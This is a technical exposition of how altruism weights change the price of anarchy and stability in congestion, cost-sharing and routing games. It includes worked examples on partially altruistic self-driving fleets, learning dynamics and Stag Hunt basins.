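The price-of-anarchy bound is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 at an altruism level of α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 1. Chen and colleagues noticed that the proof was already a smoothness argument, so the bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria and no-regret learning.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose that each user of a resource pays an amount equal to the number of users. (Every linear congestion game reduces to this case if we replace some resources with several copies.) Let a resource have x users at the equilibrium and y users at the optimum. An agent that joins it pays x + 1 and costs the x existing users 1 each, which it perceives as (1 + α)x + 1. An agent that leaves it saves the other x − 1 users 1 each, which it perceives as a benefit of α(x − 1). The resource therefore adds at most

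((1 + α)x + 1) · y − α · x(x − 1)

to the left side of the smoothness condition. For all whole numbers x and y, this is at most (5 + 4α)/3 · y² + (1 − α)/3 · x². The users of a resource pay x² in total at the equilibrium and y² at the optimum, so λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3, which gives the formula.

The inequality holds with equality when x = 2 and y = 1, and when x = y = 1. Chen and colleagues built a game with these loads, which shows that the bound is tight. Three agents share three heavy links, h1 to h3, and three light links, g1 to g3. On a light link, each user's cost is the number of users on that link. On a heavy link, it is (1 + α) times the number of users. Each agent can take either its own two links or a detour.

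| | Own links | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | h1, g1 | h2, h3, g2 |
| **Agent 2** | h2, g2 | h1, h3, g3 |
| **Agent 3** | h3, g3 | h1, h2, g1 |

When α is 0.5, each user's cost on a heavy link is 1.5 times the number of users on that link. If all three agents use their own links, each has a cost of 2.5 and the total is 7.5. If all three take the detour, every heavy link has two users and every light link has one, so each agent has a cost of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and the total is 21, which is 2.8 times as much.

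Suppose agent 1 alone goes back to its own links. It becomes the third user of h1 and the second user of g1, so its cost is 4.5 + 2 = 6.5, which is 0.5 lower than before. The move raises costs by 1.5 for each of the two agents already on h1 and by 1 for the agent on g1, and lowers them by 1.5 for each of the agents that remain on h2 and h3. The others' total cost therefore rises by 1. Agent 1 counts this as 0.5, which equals the reduction in its own cost, so it has no reason to move, whereas a selfish agent would.

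Altruism does much less damage here than in cost sharing, where the price of anarchy grows without bound as α approaches 1. An agent that leaves a congested resource helps the agents that stay, which offsets part of the harm it does elsewhere. In the three-agent game, this benefit offsets 3 out of 4 units of harm.

### Games in which altruism does not raise the bound

If the help outweighs the harm, altruism pushes agents out of a bad equilibrium. Suppose two agents each have a job to run. Machine A takes one hour for every job on it, so two jobs take two hours each. Machine B takes b hours however many jobs it has. If both agents use A, they wait 4 hours in total. An agent that moves to B waits b − 2 hours longer and saves the other agent one hour. With b = 2, a selfish agent has no reason to move, so the total can stay at 4 hours even though 3 is possible. An altruistic agent moves if α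 is above b − 2, so the agents can both stay on A only if b is at least 2 + α. The worst case is b = 2 + α, with a ratio of 4/(3 + α).

This is also the general bound for pure equilibria in symmetric singleton congestion games with linear costs. In these games, each agent picks exactly one resource from a shared list. Caragiannis and co-authors showed that the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 for selfish agents to 1 for impartial ones.

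The improvement does not extend to mixed equilibria. Suppose there are two identical machines like A, and each of two agents tosses a coin to choose one. Each agent waits 1.5 hours on average, but would wait only 1 hour if they used different machines. Neither agent can reduce its own expected wait or the expected total of 3 hours by switching machines, because the other agent is equally likely to be on either one. Its altruism weight therefore makes no difference. With m agents and m machines, the ratio is 2 − 1/m, which approaches 2 as m grows. A smoothness proof always covers mixed equilibria, so no such proof could have produced the bound of 4/(3 + α).

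Altruism also helps when each user makes up only a tiny part of the traffic. No single user measurably affects the social cost, so theorists have each altruist count the rate at which traffic like its own raises that cost. For linear costs and a common weight α, Chen and colleagues obtained a bound of 4/(3 + 2α − α²), which falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. (Traffic that mixes selfish and altruistic users needs a separate analysis.) *Internalization of social cost in congestion games* shows similarly that when a finite number of larger users can split their traffic among several routes and costs are linear, each α allows only one total cost at equilibrium, and this cost never rises as α rises. Altruists get stuck in the three-agent game because each must move all of its traffic at once or none of it.

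In valid utility games, the price of anarchy is 2 at every altruism weight. Agents in these games choose sets of resources, and welfare depends only on which resources at least one agent has chosen, with diminishing returns as more are added. Each agent earns at least as much as its choice adds to welfare, and the agents' combined earnings are no more than total welfare.

Suppose two agents place sensors and welfare is the number of areas they cover. Agent 1 can cover area 1 or area 2 and earns 1 either way. Agent 2 can cover area 1 or do nothing, and earns 1 only if it covers area 1 while agent 1 covers area 2. If agent 1 covers area 1 and agent 2 does nothing, welfare is 1, but it would be 2 if agent 1 covered area 2 and agent 2 covered area 1. Neither agent can raise its own payoff or the total by changing its action alone, so this is an equilibrium whether the agents are selfish, impartial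 or anything in between.

The proof works for every α because the selfish and altruistic parts of the reward have the same lower bound. If an agent switches, its own payoff is at least what its new choice adds to welfare. The altruistic part, which is the change in total welfare plus the agent's old payoff, is also at least that much, and so is any weighted average of the two. This makes the game smooth with λ = μ = 1. When agents maximise payoffs, the price-of-anarchy bound is (1 + μ)/λ = 2.

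### Why the best equilibrium improves

*Robust Price of Anarchy for Atomic Games with Altruistic Players*, an early version of the same research by Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, explains the rising bounds with games in which all the agents are stuck on the wrong resources. An agent that leaves makes others worse off, so altruists are more reluctant to leave. More outcomes are therefore stable, which suggests that the best stable outcome should improve even as the worst one deteriorates. The machine example shows that altruism can also make an outcome unstable, so it doesn't only add equilibria.

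The best equilibrium improves for a more direct reason. An agent that gains by leaving an optimum must make the others worse off, in total, by at least as much as it gains, so altruism always reduces its incentive to leave. When agents are impartial (α = 1), the optimum is always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

For weights below 1, Chen and colleagues used a potential function, which assigns a number to every combination of actions. When one agent changes its action, this number changes by exactly as much as that agent's perceived cost. A combination with the lowest potential is therefore an equilibrium, because no agent can lower its perceived cost by changing only its own action. In fair cost sharing with selfish agents, the potential Φ is the sum of c + c/2 + … + c/x over all facilities in use, where c is a facility's price and x is its number of users. Φ is therefore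 at least the social cost C and at most Hₙ · C, where n is the number of agents and Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

With a common weight α, the potential becomes (1 − α) · Φ + α · C, which lies between C and [(1 − α)Hₙ + α] · C. The equilibrium with the lowest potential therefore costs no more than its own potential, which is no higher than the optimum's potential. The optimum's potential is at most (1 − α)Hₙ + α times the optimum's cost, so the price of stability is at most (1 − α)Hₙ + α. For linear congestion games, the same argument gives an upper bound of 2/(1 + α).

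*On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) gives the exact price of stability for linear congestion games. On the common scale for α, it is (1 + √3)/(α + √3), which is lower than 2/(1 + α) except at α = 1, where both are 1.

| Class of games | Measure | Formula | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair cost sharing, 10 agents | Price of anarchy | n/(1 − α) | 10 | 20 | no limit |
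| Fair cost sharing, 10 agents | Price of stability, at most | (1 − α)Hₙ + α | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Linear congestion | Price of anarchy | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Linear congestion | Price of stability | (1 + √3)/(α + √3) | 1.58 | 1.22 | 1 |
| Symmetric singleton, linear | Price of anarchy, pure equilibria | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Valid utility | Price of anarchy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

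Bilò remarks that in linear congestion games, the fall in the price of stability (about 0.58 as α goes from 0 to 1) slightly more than compensates for the rise in the price of anarchy (0.5). This should not reassure a designer much, because the two figures may come from different games, and any group of agents ends up in one outcome of one game. The lower price of stability helps only if the designer can steer the agents to the good equilibrium.

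As the weight α increases above 1, the price of anarchy and the price of stability both rise without limit. Converted to the common scale, Bilò's formulas put the price of anarchy at 2 + α for α of 1 or more. Even in symmetric singleton games, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria starts to rise again, as (3 + α)/4. For negative weights, *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) gives a bound for very spiteful agents, which completes the curve for congestion games with linear costs.

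All these figures for pure equilibria assume that the game has one. Linear congestion games with altruistic agents always do, because they have a potential function. *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* reports that pure equilibria are often absent with other cost functions.

Ordinary altruism holds agents in a bad equilibrium because each agent avoids adding to the others' costs under their current strategies, even though everyone is playing the wrong strategy. Bilò and Vinci studied agents that instead consider the others' costs under a better plan. A public signal first assigns each agent a strategy, ideally from an optimal plan. Each agent then counts its own cost plus α times the extra cost it would impose on the others if they were all following the plan.

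In the three-agent game with α = 0.5, suppose the signal assigns each agent its own links, but all three have taken the detour. Agent 1 is on h2, h3 and g2, which the signal assigns to agents 2 and 3. If those two followed the signal, agent 1's presence would harm them by 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 4. By returning to its own links, agent 1 saves 0.5 for itself and removes a harm that it counts as 2, so it returns.

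With this kind of altruism and an optimal plan, the price of anarchy for linear congestion games is (5 − 2α)/(2 + α), which falls from 2.5 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. However, finding an optimal plan is computationally hard. If the plan is only within a factor of ξ of optimal, the guarantee worsens by the same factor.

### The worst game changes with α

The worst game in a class may change with α. The table below shows the price of anarchy for pure equilibria, again with ten agents and a cheap facility that costs 1, for three costs of the expensive facility.

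| Price of the expensive facility | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 19 | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 60 |
| **Bound for the whole class** | **10** | **20** | **100** |

If the price is 8, the agents can get stuck at any altruism weight α, and the weight doesn't affect how much they lose. If the price is 19 or 60, the price of anarchy stays at 1 until α reaches a threshold, then jumps. None of these games follows the smooth curve n/(1 − α), which shows only the most expensive facility on which agents with a given weight can get stuck. A designer who knows the two prices can calculate the threshold from them, so the curve is of little use.

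No single finite game's price of anarchy could follow such a curve. *Internalization of social cost in congestion games* points out that a game with finitely many outcomes has only finitely many possible social costs, so its price of anarchy for pure equilibria can change only in jumps.

The bound for a class of games can also rise while some games in the class improve. The machine example is a linear congestion game. With b = 2.2, selfish agents can get stuck at a total of 4 hours when 3.2 is possible, a ratio of 1.25. Once α is above 0.2, they no longer get stuck, and the ratio falls to 1. As α rises from 0 to 0.2, the bound for linear congestion games as a whole rises from 2.5 to about 2.64.

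Altruism does make outcomes worse in some individual congestion games, though the harm can be slight. *Internalization of social cost in congestion games* gives an example with two agents and four resources. Each agent can use either resource 1 alone or any two of the other three. With t users, resource 1 costs each of them t + 9, resource 2 costs t + 2.5, and resources 3 and 4 each cost 2t + 1. At the optimum, both agents use resource 2, one also uses resource 3, and the other also uses resource 4, for a total cost of 15. If α is below 0.75, every pure equilibrium has this form.

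When the weight is at least 0.75, there is another kind of equilibrium, in which one agent uses resource 1 and has a cost of 10 while the other uses resources 3 and 4 and has a cost of 6. Switching to resources 2 and 3 would lower the first agent's cost by 1.5 but raise the other's by 2. At a weight of 0.75, the first agent counts that increase as 1.5, so it gains nothing by switching. The price of anarchy of this game therefore rises from 1 to 16/15.

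Some games can stay inefficient whatever weight agents give to others' costs. In another example from *Internalization of social cost in congestion games*, two agents make a trip with two legs. Each leg has a road that costs each user t² and a road that costs each user 3t, where t is the number of users on that road. A bypass around both legs costs each user 5t. If each agent takes one road of each type and they share none, each has a cost of 4 and the total is 8. The total would be 7 if one agent took both t² roads and the other took the bypass, but both agents would have to change routes to reach it. A change by either one alone raises both its own cost and the total, so neither selfish nor impartial agents have a reason to switch on their own.

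The same article gives two conditions that together ensure that increasing α between 0 and 1 never raises the cost of the worst pure equilibrium. First, for any two combinations of actions, the agents can get from the first to the resource loads of the second by moving one at a time, without any resource's load ever moving away from its level in the second combination. Second, each extra user of a resource adds at least as much to the total cost as the one before. If costs are also nonnegative, the price of anarchy is at most 1/α, so every pure equilibrium is optimal at α = 1.

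Games in which each agent picks one resource from a common list meet the first condition, because agents can always move one by one from resources with too many users to resources with too few. The four-resource example does not meet it. To get from the bad equilibrium to the optimum, resource 2 has to gain two users and resource 1 has to lose one, while the loads on resources 3 and 4 end up the same, but any move by a single agent changes the load on resource 3 or 4.

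The condition gives no protection in fair cost sharing. The ten agents can move between their two facilities one at a time, but the result applies only if the cost per user does not fall as more agents use a resource. When agents split a fixed price, each new user lowers the cost for the rest, which is why altruists are reluctant to leave a facility.

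## Populations in which only some agents are altruistic

A developer rarely controls every agent in a system. The others may be people or belong to rival developers, and they keep minimising their own costs whatever the developer's agents do. Theorists have studied such mixed populations mainly in road traffic, where someone can choose the objective of the self-driving vehicles. They usually use "nonatomic" congestion games, which model traffic as a continuum in which one vehicle has no measurable effect on anyone's delay and only the amount of traffic on each road matters.

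Suppose 1,000 vehicles cross a river every morning, enough that we can treat them as a continuum. The ring road takes 20 minutes however many vehicles use it, and the bridge takes x/50 minutes when x vehicles use it. The bridge is never slower than the ring road, so selfish drivers all take it, and every trip takes 20 minutes.

An altruist also counts the delay it causes. Each vehicle on the bridge slows every other one by 1/50 of a minute, so it costs the others x/50 minutes in total, as much as its own trip takes. In general, if a road's delay is ℓ(x), one more vehicle raises the total delay on that road by the marginal cost

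ℓ(x) + x · ℓ′(x),

where ℓ′ is the rate at which the delay rises with traffic. The first term is the traveller's own delay and the second is the delay it imposes on others, so a traveller with altruism weight α minimises ℓ(x) + α · x · ℓ′(x). For impartial drivers (α = 1), the bridge has a perceived cost of x/25, and they spread out until this equals 20. Then 500 vehicles cross the bridge in 10 minutes and 500 take the ring road in 20. The average of 15 minutes is the lowest possible. The ratio of 20 to 15 is 4/3, which is also the price of anarchy for selfish traffic on any network with affine delays.

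If every traveller is impartial, every equilibrium is optimal on any network, provided that each extra vehicle on a road adds at least as much to the total delay as the one before. Under that condition, total delay is a convex function of the traffic pattern, so if a pattern is worse than optimal, moving even a small fraction of the traffic toward the optimal pattern lowers the total. For a small enough fraction, the effect of the whole shift is the sum of the effects of the individual reroutings. At least one rerouting must therefore lower the total by itself, and an altruist would make it, so the original pattern is not an equilibrium. This argument doesn't apply to the ten agents on the expensive facility, because none of them can lower the total by moving alone. It also doesn't apply to the three-agent congestion game, where each agent moves a third of all the traffic at once, so the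 effects of separate moves don't add up.

### Roads that everyone can use

In the ring road and bridge example, even one altruistic driver lowers the average travel time. If 100 of the drivers are impartial, they take the ring road, the other 900 cross the bridge in 18 minutes, and the average falls from 20 minutes to 18.2. With 300 impartial drivers, it falls to 15.8. The impartial drivers still take 20 minutes, while everyone else has a shorter trip.

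Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, proved that on parallel roads open to everyone, with convex delays, the price of anarchy is at most 1 divided by the average altruism weight, however unevenly altruism is spread. Both that paper and the later article by Chen and colleagues give tighter bounds for particular kinds of delay. With linear delays, the price of anarchy is at most 8/7, or about 1.14, if half the traffic is impartial and half is selfish, and at most 1.07 if everyone has a weight of 1/2. For any given average, the tighter bounds are highest when each traveller is either wholly selfish or impartial, and lowest when all share the same weight. A developer who makes some agents impartial and leaves the rest selfish therefore gets the weakest guarantee for a given average.

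*Fundamental Limits of Locally-Computed Incentives in Network Routing* (Brown and Marden, 2017) shows that on every network of parallel roads open to all drivers, total delay with some altruists is no higher than with only selfish drivers. This result applies to each network individually, whereas a bound for a class of networks could improve even if some network in the class got worse.

They also found a slightly more complicated network where altruism backfires. Two routes lead from the start to the destination, and each has one road whose delay equals its traffic and one with a constant delay of 1. A connecting road with no delay lets drivers take both traffic-dependent roads in one trip, and a separate direct road always takes 3. Two units of traffic make the trip. Selfish drivers split evenly between the two routes and each take 2, so the total travel time is 4.

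Now suppose one unit of the traffic consists of impartial altruists. The selfish unit can settle on the connecting road, using both congestible roads for a delay of 2. An altruist that joined either of the original routes would take 2 itself and add 1 to the delay of others. It counts this as a delay of 3, the same as on the direct road, so it may as well stay there. The total delay is then 2 + 3 = 5, or 25% more than before. Everyone in this example can use every route. The extra delay comes from the shape of the network, which is the one behind Braess's paradox, where adding a road can slow everyone down.

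A different formula for the altruistic term would not remove the risk. A toll equal to the delay a driver imposes on others affects that driver's choices in the same way as altruism. Brown and Marden studied all tolls that depend only on a road's own delay function and traffic. They showed that if some drivers ignore tolls, every such toll makes traffic worse on some network, unless it never changes anyone's route.

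### A fleet that cannot use every road

Altruism can do more damage when altruists have fewer routes available than other agents. The next example adapts a three-road construction from Brown's *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020). Suppose the city opens a tunnel that always takes 10 minutes but is closed to self-driving vehicles. Of the 1,000 vehicles, 500 now belong to a self-driving fleet and 500 have selfish human drivers. If the fleet is also selfish, it can take the bridge while the humans take the tunnel. Every trip then takes 10 minutes, and no other arrangement has a lower total travel time.

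If the fleet becomes impartial, each fleet vehicle on the bridge counts its own 10 minutes plus the 10 it imposes on others, so it is equally willing to take the 20-minute ring road. If one does, the bridge becomes slightly faster than the tunnel, and a human driver switches from the tunnel to the bridge, which brings the bridge back to 10 minutes. This can continue until the whole fleet is on the ring road, all the humans are on the bridge and the tunnel is empty, raising the average travel time from 10 minutes to 15.

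The fleet is indifferent between its two roads here, so it might also have stayed on the bridge. If the ring road takes 19 minutes, the fleet prefers it whenever the bridge has more than 475 vehicles, and the humans keep the bridge at 500. The only equilibrium then sends the whole fleet around the ring road, for an average travel time of 14.5 minutes.

When a fleet vehicle leaves the bridge, a human driver takes its place and nobody saves any time. The vehicle leaves because it calculates the benefit as if everyone else would stay where they are, in which case its departure would save the others 10 minutes in total. The humans' trips take 10 minutes before and after, so only the fleet's own passengers are worse off. A dispatcher who controlled the fleet and foresaw how the humans would react would keep it on the bridge. Brown uses a 2019 result by Sekar and colleagues that selfish travellers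 as a group never lose when others become altruistic in "series-parallel" networks, which consist of single roads and smaller series-parallel networks joined end to end or side by side.

### How large the harm can get

Brown measures the damage with the perversity index. For each game in a class, Brown divides the total delay in the worst equilibrium with some altruists by the total delay when everyone is selfish. The index is the largest such ratio in the class. An index of 1 means that altruists never increase the total delay in that class.

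The index depends on the share of selfish traffic, s, and on how steeply delays rise. Brown captures steepness by the marginal-cost ratio γ, the largest value that a road's marginal cost can reach as a multiple of its delay. For affine delays γ is 2, as on the bridge, and for polynomials of degree p it is p + 1. For series-parallel networks with convex delays, when the altruists are impartial and some travellers may lack access to some routes, the index is exactly

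1 + (γ − 1) · s if s is at most 1/2, and

1 + (γ − 1) · (1 − s) if s is above 1/2.

The harm vanishes when nearly all agents are selfish or nearly all are altruistic. It is greatest when traffic is evenly split between selfish and altruistic agents, where the ratio reaches (1 + γ)/2. For affine delays this maximum is 1.5, which is the ratio in the river example with a 20-minute ring road.

Each half of the formula follows from a short argument. When most traffic is selfish, the selfish travellers are delayed no more than before. No altruist's trip takes more than γ times as long as before, because an altruist's delay is at most the marginal cost of its route, which is at most the marginal cost of its old route. The total delay therefore grows by at most γ − 1 times the altruists' share. When most traffic is altruistic, any increase comes only from selfish travellers who change routes, and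 each adds at most γ − 1 times the old delay.

The peak of 1.5 is higher than 4/3, the price of anarchy for selfish traffic with affine delays. Going from selfishness to partial altruism can therefore increase total delay by a larger factor than going from the optimum to selfishness can. With affine delays, this holds whenever the altruists' share is between 1/3 and 2/3. With delays of degree 4, the peak is 3, the price of anarchy for selfish traffic is about 2.15, and the range widens to between roughly 29% and 71%. On general networks with arbitrarily steep delays, the price of anarchy has no limit even if only a tiny share of the traffic is selfish.

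### Networks on which more altruists never hurt

In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) show that turning selfish traffic into impartial traffic never raises the total delay in a series-parallel network if three conditions hold. Everyone must have access to every route, drivers must be free to combine roads in every way the network allows, and delays must be polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. The result holds for any initial shares of selfish and impartial traffic, so it covers each step of a gradual change as well as the comparison with an all-selfish population.

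The river crossing violates the first condition. If the tunnel admitted the fleet, impartial vehicles would take it, and everyone would need 10 minutes. Hill and Brown violate the second condition with a two-stage trip that has two roads to choose from at each stage but forbids one of the four combinations. The remaining three match the routes in the Braess network, and with a direct road alongside them, the total again rises from 4 to 5 when half the traffic becomes altruistic. Banning a single turn can therefore be enough to lose the guarantee. The guarantee can also fail on a street grid, which is not series-parallel even without such a ban.

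These results give a designer stronger evidence than the class-wide bounds for uniform altruism, where the worst game can change with the weight. *Internalization of social cost in congestion games* points out that a comparison within one game always reflects a change in behaviour. The perversity index compares outcomes with the same roads, traffic and access for everyone, changing only what some travellers want. An index of 1.5 means that there are networks where making half the vehicles impartial would raise the average delay by 50%. The index is still a worst case and doesn't show how common such networks are, so a designer who knows the network should calculate the effect directly.

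Comparing outcomes within one game can also give much tighter guarantees. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) studies drivers who accept any route up to a fraction ε slower than the fastest. With linear delays, bounds based on the price of anarchy allow the total delay to rise by a third even as ε shrinks to zero. Comparing directly with selfish traffic shows that the increase is at most about √ε for small ε, so drivers who accept routes up to 1% slower can raise the total delay by at most about 10%. On series-parallel networks where everyone has the same routes, they can raise it by at most 1%.

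### Beyond traffic

A similar danger exists in simple games of cooperation. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, consider a large population in which everyone cooperates or defects and earns the average payoff from meeting all the others. If a share u cooperates, the average payoff is

u²R + u(1 − u)(S + T) + (1 − u)²P.

They prove that altruists can lower welfare only if this function is convex in u. It is strictly convex when R + P is greater than S + T, or equivalently when fear (P − S) is greater than greed (T − R). In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, greed is greater than fear, so altruists cannot lower welfare.

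Having only some altruistic agents can do harm, for example in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T, R, P, S = 22, 21, 20, 1, where fear (P − S) is 19 and greed (T − R) is 1. Selfish agents all defect and earn 20 each. If altruists make up less than about 47% of the population, they defect too, because a few cooperators among many defectors would lower the total payoff. Above that share there is another equilibrium, in which 47% of the population cooperates and the average payoff is 16, which is 20% less than selfish agents earn.

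That equilibrium is fragile. If slightly more agents cooperate, every altruist's best response is to cooperate, and if slightly fewer do, it is to defect. But altruists can also do harm in a stable equilibrium. Suppose 60% of the agents are altruists, who all cooperate, while the selfish agents defect. This outcome is stable because any altruist that switched to defecting would lower the total payoff, yet the average payoff is only 16.3. When all the altruists cooperate, the average payoff is higher than under universal defection only if altruists make up more than 94% of the population. Universal defection is also an equilibrium at every share of altruists, so where the agents end up depends on where they start.

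### Deploying altruistic agents in stages

A fleet that grows from a few vehicles to all of them passes through the middle range, where the possible harm is greatest. The table shows average minutes per vehicle for the river crossing with a 19-minute ring road as self-driving vehicles replace human drivers. The tunnel remains closed to the fleet.

| Self-driving vehicles out of 1,000 | Selfish fleet | Fleet with α = 0.29 | Fleet with α = 1 |
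|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| 250 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12.3 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 14.5 |
| 750 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 14.5 |
| 900 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
| 1,000 | 19.0 | 15.9 | 14.5 |

An impartial fleet does worse than a selfish one until it reaches about 786 vehicles. Above that size it does better, and at full adoption it cuts the average delay by 24%. A developer who tested the reward only in a simulation where every vehicle belonged to the fleet would miss the harm it does at smaller fleet sizes.

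Hill and Brown (2023) derive the weight of 0.29 in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*. They ask what weight a designer should choose without knowing how many vehicles will adopt it. A higher weight lowers the price of anarchy at full adoption but raises the perversity index at half adoption, which is 1 + αd/2 for weight α and polynomial delays of degree d. They choose the weight at which the two ratios are equal. For affine delays, this weight is about 0.29 and both ratios are about 1.145. By comparison, the perversity index is 1.5 when half the vehicles are impartial, and the price of anarchy is 1.33 when all are selfish. For delays of degree 4, the chosen weight is about 0.22 and both ratios are about 1.43.

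The table makes this compromise look better than it is. If the ring road took 12.9 minutes, a fleet at half adoption with a weight of 0.29 could end up on it and raise the average delay by the full 14.5%. The bound on harm is also weaker between half and full adoption. At three-quarters adoption, for example, Hill and Brown's proof allows an increase of up to 22%, although the true worst case may be smaller.

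A single compromise weight makes sense only if the designer cannot observe adoption or cannot update the reward. If the designer can do both, the fleet can start out selfish and become more altruistic as the share of selfish traffic shrinks. On a series-parallel network that meets both of Hill and Brown's conditions, the fleet can be impartial from the first vehicle.

Another precaution is to limit the detours altruists may take. If they consider only routes at most 1% slower than the fastest one available to them, and delays are linear, Cheng and Jiang's limit of about 10% applies to the whole population at any level of adoption. Small detours can still help on long trips. One of their examples has ten consecutive stages, each with a choice between a road that slows with traffic and one with a constant travel time. Every driver's route is about 1% slower than the fastest, yet everyone's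 travel time is 9% lower than with selfish routing. In the river example, the same cap would keep the fleet on the bridge at half adoption, but at full adoption it would reduce the benefit of altruism from 24% to about 1%.

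## Worst-case equilibria and the outcomes that learning reaches

A price-of-anarchy bound limits how bad a stable outcome can be. It gives no information about which stable outcome trained agents are likely to reach, which their designer also needs to know. Although the bound is defined for equilibria, it also applies to many agents that never settle into one.

### Guarantees for agents that are still learning

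The smoothness bounds also apply to no-regret learners, whose average regret (the extra cost per round compared with always playing their best single action) shrinks to zero or below. Chen and colleagues measure regret in perceived costs in their proof.

Let s* be an optimal combination of actions, and let sᵗ be what the agents do in round t. For each agent, take the perceived cost it would have saved in that round by switching alone to its part of s*, and call the sum of these savings Δₜ. Smoothness then gives

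C(sᵗ) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + Δₜ/(1 − μ).

Each agent's part of s* is a single fixed action, so over many rounds the average of Δₜ is at most the sum of the agents' average regrets. As those regrets approach zero, only the first term of the bound remains, even if the agents never stop changing their actions.

Training eventually stops, usually with some regret remaining. In fair cost sharing, μ equals the altruism weight α, so the formula divides the remaining regret by 1 − α. More altruism therefore weakens the guarantee for partly trained agents by raising the multipliers on both the optimum and the regret. With ten agents at α = 0.5, the average cost is at most 20 times the optimum plus twice the agents' combined regret. At α = 0.9, the bound is 100 times the optimum plus ten times the combined regret.

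The guarantee is broad partly because no regret is a weak requirement. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs no-regret algorithms that end up taking only strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other agents do.

Some learners don't meet even this requirement. Suppose drivers choose between two identical roads, each with a delay equal to the fourth power of its traffic, and every driver takes whichever road was empty yesterday. They all end up on the same road every day, and the total delay is 16 times the optimum. The price of anarchy for selfish traffic with such delays is only about 2.15, but that bound doesn't apply here because a driver who stuck to one road would have halved their average delay. Piliouras and colleagues prove that standard learning algorithms can fall into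 swings this inefficient if they react strongly to each day's delays. The usual convergence proofs avoid the problem by assuming very small learning steps.

Deep reinforcement learning is generally not proven to achieve no regret, so the bound is a guarantee for agents trained that way only if the developer checks how much regret they have.

### How often ten altruists get stuck

In the earlier example, ten agents with α = 0.5 could get stuck on a facility costing 19 when one costing 1 was available. To see how likely that is, suppose each agent picks its first facility by tossing a fair coin. We then repeatedly pick one agent at random, and it switches facilities if doing so lowers its perceived cost.

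| Agents that start on the expensive facility | Probability | Chance that all ten end up there |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1 |
| 9 | 10/1024 | 1/10 |
| 8 or fewer | 1013/1024 | 0 |

If nine agents start on the high-cost facility, they get stuck only if the lone agent on the low-cost one moves first and rejoins them. Once two agents are on the low-cost facility, nobody wants to go back. The total probability of getting stuck is therefore 2/1024, or about 0.2%. The group's average cost is 1.035 times the optimum, although its price of anarchy is 19. Selfish agents always reach the low-cost facility, so altruism raises the average cost, but by only 3.5%.

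Agents that keep exploring are even less likely to stay stuck. When all ten agents are on the expensive facility, each perceives staying as only 0.05 cheaper than leaving. If the others each try the cheap facility in as few as 0.7% of rounds, leaving becomes better, because the agent may then have someone to share with. If the expensive facility's price is 11 instead of 19, the agents lose less by being stuck, but they must explore in about 8% of rounds to escape.

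This trade-off is common in worst-case examples. A game usually attains a bound exactly only if the agents in the bad equilibrium are indifferent about leaving. If they strictly preferred to stay, one could make the outcome slightly worse and it would still be an equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues studied the standard examples that make the bound of 5/2 tight for selfish agents in linear congestion games. They proved that the bad equilibria are unstable and that smooth learning processes reach them from almost no starting point. If the costs are adjusted slightly so that agents strictly prefer to stay, learning reaches the bad equilibrium from some starting points, but only a negligible share.

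The three-agent game that attains the bound of 2.8 for altruists at α = 0.5 has the same weakness. When all three agents take the detour, each is indifferent about returning to its own links. But if the other two each return with probability p, returning too lowers an agent's perceived cost (its own cost plus half the others') by 7.5p. Any experimenting therefore leads the group away from the bad equilibrium.

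Small groups get stuck more often. When agents switch one at a time, the chance of getting stuck in the ten-agent example is 2/2ⁿ, where n is the number of agents. The same formula applies to the two purchasing agents, so they end up sharing the expensive cluster half the time, whether they are selfish, impartial or in between.

### How altruism changes the basins in a Stag Hunt

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player Stag Hunts, the basin of the better equilibrium grows as either agent becomes more prosocial.

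In their model, each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt and takes the action that is best given that belief. It then sees what its partner did and adjusts its belief in that direction. In the R, S, T, P notation, where hunting is cooperating and foraging is defecting, an agent hunts if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above

p* = [(P − S) − α(T − P)] / [(1 + α)(R + P − S − T)].

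If both agents start with beliefs above their thresholds, both hunt, which makes each more confident that the other will hunt again. If both start below, both forage and become less confident. If only one starts above, the outcome depends on how fast each adjusts.

Suppose hunting together pays 2 each, foraging always pays 1 and hunting alone pays −2. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above 3/4. For an impartial agent, the threshold is 3/8. If initial beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, making both agents impartial raises the share of starting points where both are above their thresholds from 6% to 39%, and lowers the share where both are below from 56% to 14%. If only one agent is impartial, the shares are 16% and 28%.

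Mutual foraging remains an equilibrium at every altruism weight, with half the best possible payoff. The price of anarchy over pure equilibria therefore stays at 2 and doesn't reflect the improvement.

The theorem also shows that if either agent is prosocial enough, it will hunt whatever it believes its partner will do, and its partner will learn to hunt too. This requires a prosocial weight that reaches the fear threshold, but no weight can reach it in this example because T equals P.

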